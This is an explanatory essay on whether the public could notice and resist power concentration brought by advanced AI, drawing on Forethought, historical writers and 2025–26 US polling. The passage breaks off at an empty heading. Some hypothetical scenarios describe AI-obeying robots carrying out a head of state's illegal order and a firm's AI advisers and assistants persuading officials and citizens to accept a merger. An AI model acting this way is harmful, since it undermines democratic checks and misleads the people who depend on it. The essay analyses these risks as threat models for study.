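# Can the public understand and resist the concentration of power that advanced AI may bring?

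## What is the worry, and what would the public have to do about it?

Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations have so much control that others can no longer check them. Every society has some concentration of power. Some researchers expect far more of it from advanced AI, by which they mean systems that do most kinds of work at least as well as skilled people. Some of them also expect ordinary people to miss the change as it happens, or to see it and fail to stop it.

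Rose Hadshar's forum post *New 80k problem profile* describes the risk as one in which AI lets a small group of humans build up vast, unchecked power over everyone else. Hadshar works at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The post announced her 80,000 Hours piece *Extreme power concentration*, one of the few general introductions to the subject, first published in April 2025 and revised that December. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice.

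She starts by observing that power today is unequal but still fairly spread out. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, yet no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output and no company for as much as 1%. Walmart's revenue, the largest of any company, equals about 0.6% of world output, and even that overstates its share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it resells as well as the value it adds.

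### Why AI might push power into fewer hands

Few organisations can afford to build the strongest systems. Hadshar cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $480 million, the highest figure for any model when she wrote. Business use is also concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, which let a firm's own software use a model. This market share covers one kind of product, and customers can change supplier, so it is far from political control. But it shows how few firms the rest of the economy has begun to depend on.

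A lead in AI might also compound. Once AI systems can do AI research, the company with the best systems can use them to build better ones, and it may pull away before its rivals catch up. Researchers call the extreme version of this an intelligence explosion, and they disagree strongly about whether one will happen and how large it would be.

The other half of the argument is that large undertakings depend on many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Any of those people can refuse an order, talk to a journalist, strike or quit, so anyone who wants to do something very large has to persuade many others that it is at least tolerable. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that dictators face the same limit, because they need soldiers, civil servants and a working economy. If AI systems could do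 all these jobs, a ruler or a chief executive could manage without these people or their consent.

Hadshar also expects wealth to turn into power much faster once AI systems can do the work of employees. A billionaire who wants a hundred thousand more workers now has to find people with the right skills, get them to agree and organise them, and she told 80,000 Hours in an interview that organisations stop running efficiently beyond a certain size. Copying an AI system takes only computing power. She expects the rich to gain most, because they can buy more computing power and because companies already keep some of their models from the public.

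### Three forms it could take

In an AI-enabled power grab, the quick form of power concentration, a small group uses AI to seize control of a state by force, fraud or legal manoeuvre. Forethought gives an example in which military officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a period of tension with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Later, the head of state gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out. A coup may not need many robots. Hadshar notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Those plotters succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside, and she also grants that coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

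A few companies could come to dominate without a coup. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented firm, Apex AI, which gets ahead in AI research in 2029 and wins three of the nine seats on a government council that runs all American AI development. Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with its main rival, the council's economic models predict collapse if he goes ahead, and his proposal fails. Citizens ask their AI assistants about the merger, and the assistants, which mostly run on the two firms' models, defend it persuasively. The story is deliberately stylised, but a simpler version of the concern does not depend on AI becoming very capable. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, which comes from outside the field of AI safety, treats the power of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta as already a problem,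 and adds that the technology often works poorly even at what it is meant to do.

Gradual disempowerment is slower, and nobody has to intend it. It is the loss of human influence as AI replaces the work and participation that institutions now need from people. For example, if a government drew most of its revenue from AI companies and very little from wages, elections could continue, but the state would no longer depend on healthy, educated taxpayers. It would lose one of its practical reasons for looking after them. With gradual disempowerment, AI systems themselves may end up making the important decisions. Hadshar excludes that outcome from her definition, though she regards the distinction as a matter of convenience.

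The forms can lead to one another. Wealth buys political influence, influence makes a power grab easier, and a successful grab brings more wealth. Hadshar is most worried about such combinations.

These are all forecasts. Forethought acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when AI will surpass human experts, and says that the dangers it describes depend on systems much more advanced than those of April 2025. The survey evidence is weak because researchers gave dates almost seventy years apart for nearly the same event. Those who had published in leading AI venues gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that human labour would be fully automated by 2116. Even among people who take the risk seriously, some think power grabs are far-fetched while others think they are the central concern.

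Hadshar also lists several reasons why power might stay spread out: AI may turn out less capable than expected, competition may keep good models cheap and widely available, existing law may redistribute the gains, and would-be usurpers may not trust AI systems to stay loyal to them. She thinks extreme concentration is far from certain but likely enough to be very concerning. Her view and Forethought's are not independent, since she co-wrote its report on coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. The field is small. She knows of a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who work on the problem, and as of September 2025 she knew of one public grant programme devoted to it, worth $4 million.

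### The pessimistic claim

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available means of correction fail. Those means include courts, legislatures, rival companies and the public, on which most of the others depend in a democracy.

The pessimistic claim fills that gap. It holds that the general public will not work out how to handle the power that advanced technology gives to elites. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar in December 2025, put the natural objection to her: almost nobody wants this outcome, so why would the vast majority not prevail? An answer has to say where the majority would fall down, and for that it helps to set out what the public would have to do:

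1. Notice that control is moving to a small group.
2. Understand how this is happening and what would check it.
3. Care enough to put it ahead of other concerns when voting or acting.
4. Organise, so that scattered objections become joint pressure.
5. Win: change a law, a contract, an election result or a company's conduct.
6. Do all this in time, while those in power still have to respond.

80,000 Hours' interview describes how things could go wrong at most of these points. Outsiders may be unable to find out who has the best models or what companies and officials have agreed in private. People who do see something may take it for ordinary lobbying and corruption. A war or the loss of a job will feel more urgent than the balance of power, and if AI makes everyone with savings rich, many may be content to do nothing.

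*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that platforms use AI to change hiring, pay and the monitoring of work faster than workers can respond collectively. A campaign that needs ten years to succeed is of little use if the change takes three. Even people who have organised may not win. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) notes that the state often pushes back when people resist automated decisions in public administration.

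If all six steps are necessary, the public fails if it misses any one of them. Suppose it has an 80% chance at each step, given success at the earlier ones. Its chance of completing all six is then about 26% (0.8⁶). With a 90% chance at each step, it is still only about 53%.

This calculation is easy to abuse, because anyone can make success look less likely by dividing the process into more steps. The probability of each step also has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. A public that has noticed a danger, understood it and come to care about it is much more likely to organise than a public picked at random, so using unconditional probabilities makes the estimate too low.

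Failure at the first five steps is provisional unless time runs out, because people who fail to notice something this year may notice it next year, and a defeated campaign can try again. Much of the pessimist's case therefore depends on the deadline. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure are together too slow. It presents a simulation in which the chance to intervene closes around 2027, and puts the probability that the present course leads to stable autocracy at more than 50%. The author also expects the post to be wrong in specific ways. The date depends on one person's assumptions about how fast AI displaces workers, and is only as reliable as they are. Hadshar thinks that extreme concentration would be hard to undo but distrusts claims that anything would last for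 ever.

### Whether every step is necessary

An optimist can grant that most people will never follow any of this and still reject the conclusion, because people act against parts of a problem for reasons of their own. A woman with no theory of elites might oppose a data centre, a building full of computers that train or run AI systems, because she fears it will raise her electricity bill. If she and her neighbours stop the project, they have limited what a very large company can do, and they have reached the fifth step while skipping most of the second. *Extreme power concentration*, another forum post, about research on the problem, expects economic effects to drive the public's response to AI more than catastrophic risks do. If that is right, partial motives like hers are the ones to watch.

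Dutch campaigners organised against a single government system, SyRI, which combined personal data to flag people for possible fraud. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* credits movements like this with bringing an argument about values back into public life, which no check inside an automated system could have done.

Not everyone has to act. Hadshar thinks that narrower groups, such as journalists and the courts, may matter more as checks than the public at large, so it matters how they will get their information in ten or twenty years. Her first reason for optimism is that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including people who are powerful now, who would lose if a smaller group overtook them. Her second is that useful measures have already been proposed, including audits that look for hidden loyalties in AI systems and tighter security inside AI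 companies. Specialists would carry these out, and a public that had never heard of them could still benefit. She does not claim to know that these measures would be enough, since so few people have tried anything.

The weakness of this reply is that people who are moved by only part of the problem can end up fixing only that part. Hadshar imagines voters who have lost their incomes and press for larger state payments, while neglecting the checks on government that they will need once they live on those payments. They might win everything they ask for and still have less say than before. So the reply works best where one remedy would address both a private grievance and the public danger, as may be true with a data centre, and it is weakest where money can settle the grievance. It is also unclear whether people will keep enough leverage (labour, taxes, votes and obedience that they can withhold)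 to enforce what they win.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. For noticing and understanding, the useful surveys test what people know and who they think is in control, because someone can distrust AI companies without knowing anything about them. Evidence of caring includes how people rank AI against prices or health care, and whether it changes their vote. Membership, money and turnout are signs of organisation, especially if they last beyond the first burst of anger. Judging whether a campaign won means estimating what would have happened without it, since companies also cancel projects because of cost. Timing is the hardest to assess because, although historians can measure how long past campaigns took, nobody knows how long this one has.

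Most of the available evidence comes from the United States, and most of it from 2025 and 2026. The American focus makes some sense, since the three companies with 88% of that business market are all American, but the evidence is a poor guide to the almost six billion people who cannot remove their government in a fair election. Recent polls and ballots also show how people behave while employers still need them and officials still fear losing their votes, whereas the pessimists' worst scenarios begin after both conditions have ended.

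## Who has doubted that the public could cope, and who has disagreed?

The pessimistic claim is much older than AI. Around 1900 Leo Tolstoy wrote that where a few people hold power over the majority and oppress it, every victory over nature will only add to that power. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, feared that dominant groups would use science to increase their power, putting it ahead of human happiness. The novelist Aldous Huxley (1947) quoted Tolstoy and thought events had proved him right, though he added that science was never the only cause.

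None of these remarks explains why the majority would put up with it. Later writers have tried to explain this, but they give different reasons and expect the public to fail at different steps.

### Russell and Orwell on revolt

Russell returned to the subject in the early 1950s. *The Impact of Science on Society* defines an oligarchy as any system that confines ultimate power to one section of the community. Russell thought modern technology made oligarchies stronger because it depends on large organisations, which tend to merge until the state has absorbed nearly all of them. The government then runs the schools, owns the paper and the broadcasting stations, has informers who make even private complaint dangerous, and holds weapons that no crowd can face. Russell concluded that no revolution could succeed in a modern country without the support of a considerable part of the armed forces,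 and that a government could buy the soldiers' loyalty by letting them live better than the average worker. The poorer the workers are, the less this costs, so their misery helps to keep the system stable.

His best-known line on revolt comes from a more speculative passage, in which he imagined rulers who used drugs, schooling and selective breeding until they and their subjects were almost different species. Revolt would then be as unthinkable as "an organized insurrection of sheep against the practice of eating mutton". Such subjects would fail at the first of the six steps, because they could no longer form a criticism of their rulers. In the less speculative version, people know they are oppressed but fail at the fourth and fifth steps, because they cannot safely organise and could not beat the army if they did.

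Russell also doubted that people could control the organisations they build to protect themselves. His part-time gardener in Pennsylvania, who spent most of the day making munitions, told him triumphantly that his union had won the closed shop, so the employer could hire only union members. A little later the union raised its dues and spent all the extra money on its secretary's salary. Nobody could object without seeming to help the employers. Russell thought the same thing happened in any organisation with an enemy to fight. That would include any organisation the public formed to resist powerful companies.

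He limited his pessimism to governments that are secure and do not depend on popular support. England had been an oligarchy in the early nineteenth century, and he thought this ended chiefly because landowners and industrialists quarrelled. Each side supported the other's workers, and between them they passed the Factory Acts and repealed the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain. He also expected dictatorships to fall behind in science, as Germany had when Hitler drove out Jewish physicists, and so to lose to democracies in the end. He made an exception for a worldwide dictatorship, which would have no rivals.

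Later events count against parts of Russell's argument. He predicted that Soviet military technology would be markedly inferior to the West's within fifteen years, but the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. He also could not see how an internal revolt could free a modern dictatorship. In East Germany in 1989, mass demonstrations helped to end communist rule while heavily armed security forces held back. He was right that the outcome would depend on the armed forces, but their privileges had not made them willing to shoot.

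George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb*, had reached a similar conclusion in October 1945 by considering only how expensive and difficult weapons were to make. He argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend to be despotic, while a cheap and simple one gives ordinary people a chance. Craftsmen almost anywhere could make a musket, and he credited the musket with the success of the American and French revolutions. Only a few industrial states could make tanks and bombers, and perhaps three or four could make the atomic bomb. He feared that the bomb would leave the exploited with no power to revolt, while the states that owned it, unable to conquer one another, went on ruling the world between them for a very long time.

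Orwell thought the public fails at the fifth step, however well it does at the first four. He also noticed a failure of attention. Newspapers had printed diagrams of protons and neutrons, but hardly anyone in print had asked how hard the bomb was to make, which he thought was the most urgent question for the public.

Orwell's rule did badly in its first test, the atomic bomb. Over the next thirty years most of Europe's colonies became independent, and Vietnamese forces outlasted the United States despite its thousands of nuclear warheads. The bomb was too destructive to use against a revolt. A government could use advanced AI every day to watch, persuade or police people, so AI might fit the rule better than the bomb did, provided it stays expensive.

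### Wiener's appeal to a union

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, tried to do something about the problem. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, because a leading industrial corporation had asked him for advice on automatic machinery. His letter, online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), describes the system he would have told the company to build. A small, cheap, fast computer would take readings from photocells and thermometers and turn the shafts of other machines. Sensors would report the position of the shafts back to the computer so that it could correct its own work. Wiener expected this to produce a car assembly line without workers. He guessed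 that a critical situation would arise within ten to twenty years, or that a war could bring mass unemployment within two.

Wiener had refused the company, but he knew that someone else would soon give it the same advice. So he asked Reuther to take the matter seriously enough to form a policy, and suggested two. The union could help produce the machines and put the profits into an organisation that worked for the benefit of labour, or it could try to suppress the idea completely. Wiener promised to support either policy without payment. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for an industrial group honest and secure enough to trust with the technology, and he knew of none.

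Reuther answered by telegram four days later. He said he was deeply interested, wanted to meet once the union's negotiations with Ford were over, and asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit, according to the text printed in *Progress without People* by the historian David Noble. The two stayed in touch, and the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists copies of letters from 1949 to 1952. But *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a LessWrong post, quotes a later paper which found that Wiener's approaches to labour never produced the joint planning he thought necessary. Wiener also failed to reach the general public through *The New York Times*, which invited him to write about the machine age in 1949 and asked him to redraft the piece, but never ran it. *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013), a note on the archive site Monoskop, reports that a researcher found the piece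 in the university's archives in 2012.

Wiener feared that the people best placed to manage the fourth step would fail at the first and third. He told Reuther that earlier approaches to union leaders had got nowhere, and he blamed them for looking no further than the shop floor. The exchange suggests that caring was the harder step, since Reuther grasped the point at once but a contract with Ford came first. One telegram is weak evidence of his priorities, but it is what one would expect from a union leader whose members judged him on the next contract.

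Some workers resisted new machines without their leaders' support. Miners struck in 1949–50, partly over a new coal-cutting machine, and stayed out after their union ordered them back. Car workers walked out against automation in the 1950s without union approval. Left-wing critics accused Reuther of telling them not to fight progress. If the critics were right, the workers had noticed, understood and cared, but their own union stopped them.

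The unemployment Wiener predicted did not come when he expected. More than a million American factory workers lost their jobs to automation in a first wave that began in the 1960s, 160,000 of them members of Reuther's union. But the LessWrong post puts overall unemployment at around 6% when Wiener wrote and around 7% in later decades, against 20% in the Great Depression. It concludes that he trusted one argument that felt strong and ignored the ways an economy creates other work for people. Commenters replied that he meant machines that could match an average person's judgement, which did not yet exist when they wrote, so he was wrong only about the timing. The post and the commenters can both be right. The union never made a joint plan with him, and it did not face the catastrophe he expected in the following twenty years. People who have lived through premature warnings have some reason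 to discount the next one.

### Joy and Harari on people nobody needs

By 2000 the worry had spread from factory workers to almost everyone. That year Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote an essay for *Wired* magazine called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". It quotes a passage about what might happen if humans kept control of intelligent machines. Ordinary people would control their own cars and computers, while a tiny elite would control the large systems. Better techniques would give the elite a firmer hold on everybody else, and people whose work was no longer needed would be a burden to it. A ruthless elite might kill them, while a kind one would keep them fed and occupied and treat anyone who became discontented, so that they lived like domestic animals.

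Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned only on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose letter bombs had killed three people. Joy condemned the murders but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning. By that reasoning, the public would fail at the fifth step because it would have nothing left to bargain with. Under a kind elite, most people might not get past the third step.

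Joy himself was most afraid of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because small groups or even individuals might one day use them to cause mass destruction. Orwell held nearly the opposite view, that ordinary people needed cheap and powerful weapons. Joy believed that people were so used to scientific breakthroughs that they had not understood what was new about these, and that the last chance to assert control was close, which puts the failure at the second and sixth steps. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research, and relied on governments to verify this and scientists to refuse the work, which left little role for a mass movement.

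The best-known version of the argument about superfluous people is in the historian Yuval Noah Harari's *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018). He wrote that irrelevance is much harder to struggle against than exploitation, since exploiters need the people they exploit. Harari contrasted the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions, made by people who were vital to the economy but had no political power, with the 2016 votes for Donald Trump and Brexit. He thought many of those voters still had political power but feared they were losing their economic value, and were in a hurry to use that power before it was too late.

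In Harari's account, the public notices, cares and votes in large numbers, but it may misunderstand what is happening to it, and he expects it to run out of time and lose. Pensioners are an awkward case for him. Few of them work, yet elected governments court them because they can vote and ignoring them is politically damaging. For Harari to be right, people's irrelevance at work must eventually weaken their vote as well.

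### Quiet work or public campaigning

In the 2010s, the people most worried about advanced AI rarely asked the public for anything. The AI safety community, a loose network of researchers and writers who want to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe, put most of its effort into technical research and relationships with the companies building the systems, and a little into advising officials. *Our current big stupid*, a self-critical LessWrong post, describes a community that spent the decade to 2023 trying to stop people from building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, and that thought it gauche to ask governments to make building dangerous AI illegal.

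Commenters on the post defended the old approach, for reasons that reflect how the community saw the public. One thought there had been no choice before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because hardly anyone expected general AI soon and no politician could have been expected to care. Another argued that a ban only delays things, since someone will eventually build the technology, and that effort is better spent on making it safe. Several distrusted politics itself. They recalled how quickly COVID precautions had become a sign of party loyalty, and one feared that activists would gradually replace those trying to think clearly. Officials and advisers also often could not discuss their work in public, so some of the existing policy work was out of sight. And many safety researchers worked at the AI companies or hoped to influence them, and a public campaign against those companies could have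 ended their access.

Opinion began to shift within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked in "Let's think about slowing down AI" why a community that feared extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing it down. She pointed out that societies had held back other valuable technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning. She also suspected that the most stubborn sceptics of AI risk were clustered in intellectual circles close to the community, and that other people would be easier to persuade.

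In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer announced such a pause in the following six months, but newspapers around the world reported the demand.

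That September, Holly Elmore, who went on to lead the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that the community should take its case straight to the public, and that this would help people working inside institutions. Insiders have to ask for what seems acceptable, she argued, and campaigners can widen that range by asking for what they think is needed.

The most striking convert was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. According to *Our current big stupid*, its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was still so doubtful about policy in early 2023 that he thought anyone attempting it should first try to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, to learn how hard policy is. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published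 a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

One commenter explained the change with illustrative numbers. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if the community works on making AI safe, and at 99% if it works on a ban. Safety research is then the better choice. If that person later revises the figures to 99% for research and 95% for a ban, the ban becomes the better choice, although it will probably fail, because it offers a 5% chance of survival against 1% for research. Someone who started from the same numbers but came to put the chance of catastrophe with safety research at 10% would sensibly continue with it. On this account, the turn to the public owed more to despair about safety research than to any new faith in the public. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had been far gloomier than 50% well before 2023.

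*Our current big stupid* argues that the correction had not gone far enough. It imagines a moment when 40% of people realise that AI could take over, perhaps because another 1% of the population is losing its job every month. It argues that governments could do a great deal with that much support, such as controlling the manufacture of AI chips as strictly as uranium enrichment, but that hardly anyone had worked out the details. The community had already found the public fairly receptive to regulation once, and had had nothing ready to offer. On this view, the experts failed because they assumed that the public would not listen and so did not ask.

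It is unclear whether 40% would be enough. A commenter cited a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who tested whose preferences best predicted which policies the United States adopted. The scores were 0.76 for economic elites, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. A reply quoted the mathematician Spencer Greenberg, who noted that all three together explained only 7% of the variation in what passed and concluded that the study had failed to explain why policies pass. That weakens the claim that elites decide everything, but it isn't evidence that the public decides much.

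### Resignation or resistance

Some other writers on LessWrong are more pessimistic than the people who wanted a plan for 40%, and expect the public to lose its ability to revolt. They argue that rulers have had to keep their people reasonably content because large crowds could overwhelm them, and because soldiers hesitated to fire on such crowds or changed sides. A state that AI protects would face neither risk. Russell made a similar argument, but his rulers still needed the loyalty of their soldiers, and only that. On this view, once revolt becomes impossible, the public fails permanently at the fifth step and the outcome depends entirely on the sixth.

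Their critics in the comments have mostly disputed the history. One denied that successful revolutions had ever depended on overwhelming numbers. He said the American, French and Bolshevik revolutionaries had at best equalled their opponents in number, and won because they were better coordinated and struck first. The reply was that a thousand people against a hundred defenders at the Bastille looked like superior numbers, and that troops who stay away or change sides should not count as the government's. By the end the two were close to agreeing that the loyalty of the armed forces matters more than the size of the crowd. That supports the pessimistic view only if machines replace human troops, which suggests that people who want the public to remain able to resist should oppose that change in particular. Other commenters doubted that voting offered a way out, because they thought democracy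 rested on the economic and military usefulness of ordinary people.

A much larger and more varied group answered questions about the public's prospects in the winter of 2025–26. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports a canvass by Elon University, which invited more than 4,000 technology experts and heard from 386. Because fewer than one in ten replied and the sample was not random, the percentages describe only the people who answered. The questions were about AI's influence on everyday life, and only some respondents brought up who controls it.

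Among those who answered, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. Of the same group, 45% expected people to be only a little resilient to this change or not resilient at all, and about half expected them to be somewhat to very resilient. Many wrote that most people would accept AI's influence passively and feel no need for resilience. Adam Thierer, a technology policy expert, disagreed and predicted that the coming years would be humanity's "finest moment" because people have always found ways to adapt to new challenges.

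The essays by Day, Jackson and Cascio in *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, a chapter of the canvass, show what passive acceptance might look like and reach different conclusions from rather similar premises. Rosalie Day, who co-founded a company that provides software for clinical research, expects most people to respond "with a despondent shrug". Her example is the software that has ranked job applicants for the past two decades. Employers adopted it to save money and did not question how it chose, and people discovered only recently that it favoured applicants with conventional careers. She thinks the public understands too little about information technology to prevent AI's owners from reshaping the relationship between business and government, which is a failure at the second step.

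The futurist Jamais Cascio expects a world of "getting by", with enough entertainment and good-enough results for most people to go on with their lives. In his view, the groups that object most, such as artists and environmentalists, have very little power. He allows that companies may overreach and provoke a backlash, but he has concluded from thirty years of forecasting that change rarely comes from people behaving differently. He puts more hope in someone building AI with fewer drawbacks.

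Maggie Jackson, who writes about attention and uncertainty, also calls complacency the biggest danger, but she is the most hopeful of the three. She argues that unthinking adoption is normal in the first years of any technology and that public debate matures later. She already sees signs of resistance, such as universities going back to oral or handwritten exams. In her examples, people protect their own habits and standards, but they don't take any power away from AI companies.

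Most of the experts Anderson and Rainie canvassed said individual grit would not be enough, and they wanted institutions to act first. They proposed independent safety audits, a right to challenge automated decisions, and citizens' assemblies with a say in how AI is used locally, among other measures. Governments and companies would have to grant nearly all of these, and the optimistic respondents were counting on them to do so.

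## What do people know and believe about who controls AI, and how much do they care?

The experts Elon University surveyed predicted how ordinary people would react to AI. Pollsters have asked ordinary people similar questions, mostly in the United States and mostly in 2026. Their polls are relevant to the first three of the six steps (noticing, understanding and caring) and to some extent to the fourth, because people who think they can't change anything are unlikely to organise.

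### Hearing about AI and understanding it

Most Americans have heard about AI, and many use it. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 78% said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 67% said they had used it at least a few times in the past month (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, though Pew changed the question in between.

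These figures measure how much attention people think they have paid. Someone can use ChatGPT every day without knowing who owns it, who regulates it, or what its makers want from the government. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which covered 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, found that 90% had heard of ChatGPT and 51% had heard of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. But when asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

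Many were also unsure about broader questions. A third could not say whether the regulations that AI companies propose are meant to protect the public or the companies, and 35% were not sure whether the government or the companies should have the final say in disputes over safety. Verasight was not testing knowledge, and people who admit they don't know are in a better position than people who are confident and wrong. But the second step requires some idea of what would check the companies, and more than half of the sample had no view on an actual dispute about who should check them.

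### Who people think holds the power

People hesitate less when a pollster asks about the companies' power in general. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes a May YouGov survey that gave 2,064 adults a list of possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities said the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities said the companies wanted to advance science and medicine and to make everyday tasks simpler. So people were willing to attribute most of the listed motives to the companies, including the good ones.

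A poll for the Little Tech Association, a lobby group for smaller technology firms, got a more one-sided answer. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports that 71% of 1,275 adults in July 2026 thought large technology companies had too much power, and 2% thought they had too little. The association wants stricter limits on its members' biggest competitors, so it had a reason to ask this question and publish the answer. The wording may have widened the 69-point gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

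An online survey of 1,000 registered voters a year earlier asked more directly about AI. In it, 59% said that AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it (Napolitan News Service, *Strong Majority Says AI Gives More Power To Tech Companies Than Users*, 2025). This doesn't necessarily show alarm, because someone could say the same about supermarkets and shoppers without thinking that anything needed to change.

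The best evidence that opinion has moved comes from a question Fox News has asked twice. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (Fox News, 2026) reports that 52% of 1,002 registered voters in June 2026 saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% chose big government. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of party in the White House can't explain the shift. But the question doesn't mention AI, and voters may have had social media or online shopping in mind.

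Most voters agree that Big Tech is a threat when a pollster raises the idea, but the same poll suggests that hardly anyone raises it unprompted when the subject is AI. Voters also described how they felt about AI, apparently in their own words, and Fox sorted the answers into groups. Fourteen per cent called it innovative or helpful, 14% called it a bad idea, 12% were cautious, and 10% called it dangerous or said they were afraid. Threats to jobs came up in 5% of answers and the potential for abuse in 3%. None of the groups Fox reported concerned the companies' power.

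Distrust of the industry is also not rising everywhere. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. The share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found harsher views of the people who run the companies, with only 3% having a lot of trust in them and 45% having none at all.

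Quinnipiac also came closest to asking about the misuse of AI by people in power. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. This fits concern about AI-enabled power grabs better than it fits film plots about machines rebelling. But Quinnipiac didn't specify which humans, so respondents might have been thinking of a terrorist, a fraudster, a foreign army or their own president. Someone could also agree with every statement about Big Tech's power without having considered a power grab.

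Americans do worry about a more familiar form of concentrated influence, money in politics. In April 2026, 74% called its role a very big problem for the country, including 70% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). About as many said the same of the cost of health care (73%), and fewer said it of inflation (66%). An optimist could reasonably say that the public already recognizes the kind of problem that worries the researchers, and that campaigners only need to connect AI to it.

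### What people say they want

Large majorities want AI to develop more slowly and under more control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. A YouGov poll in July found 63% and 2% for the same answers. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* cites an earlier YouGov poll in which 71% said too quickly, so differences of a few points between polls mean little.

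Most people also want outside checks on AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were against it. When it offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests, and 81% would let the federal government block the release of a system it found to pose a risk.

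Some of these measures would move power from companies to the state, and respondents seem to accept this. In Verasight's sample, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say over AI companies, while 15% preferred the companies. But many of the scenarios that worry Forethought involve a head of state or a faction inside the government. A power to block releases could protect the public from a reckless company, but it could also let a president punish a company that refused an order. A poll that asks only whether the government should have this power can't show whether people have thought about who would check its use.

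The most radical proposal with majority support is a law proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Verasight found 69% support when it described the proposal as coming from "a Senator". Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported this as a sign that a fringe idea had become a majority position. She also mentioned objections, including property rights, the effect on investment, and the wording of the survey.

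Verasight offered only four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, so nobody could say they were unsure. Most supporters were also lukewarm, with 21% supporting the transfer strongly and 48% somewhat. In the three questions where Verasight did let people say they were unsure or didn't know enough, between 33% and 56% did so. If the same shares had done so here, and the remaining people had split as before, support would have been between 30% and 46%. Supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but the poll would no longer have shown that most Americans wanted the public to own half of each company.

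### How a question can produce agreement

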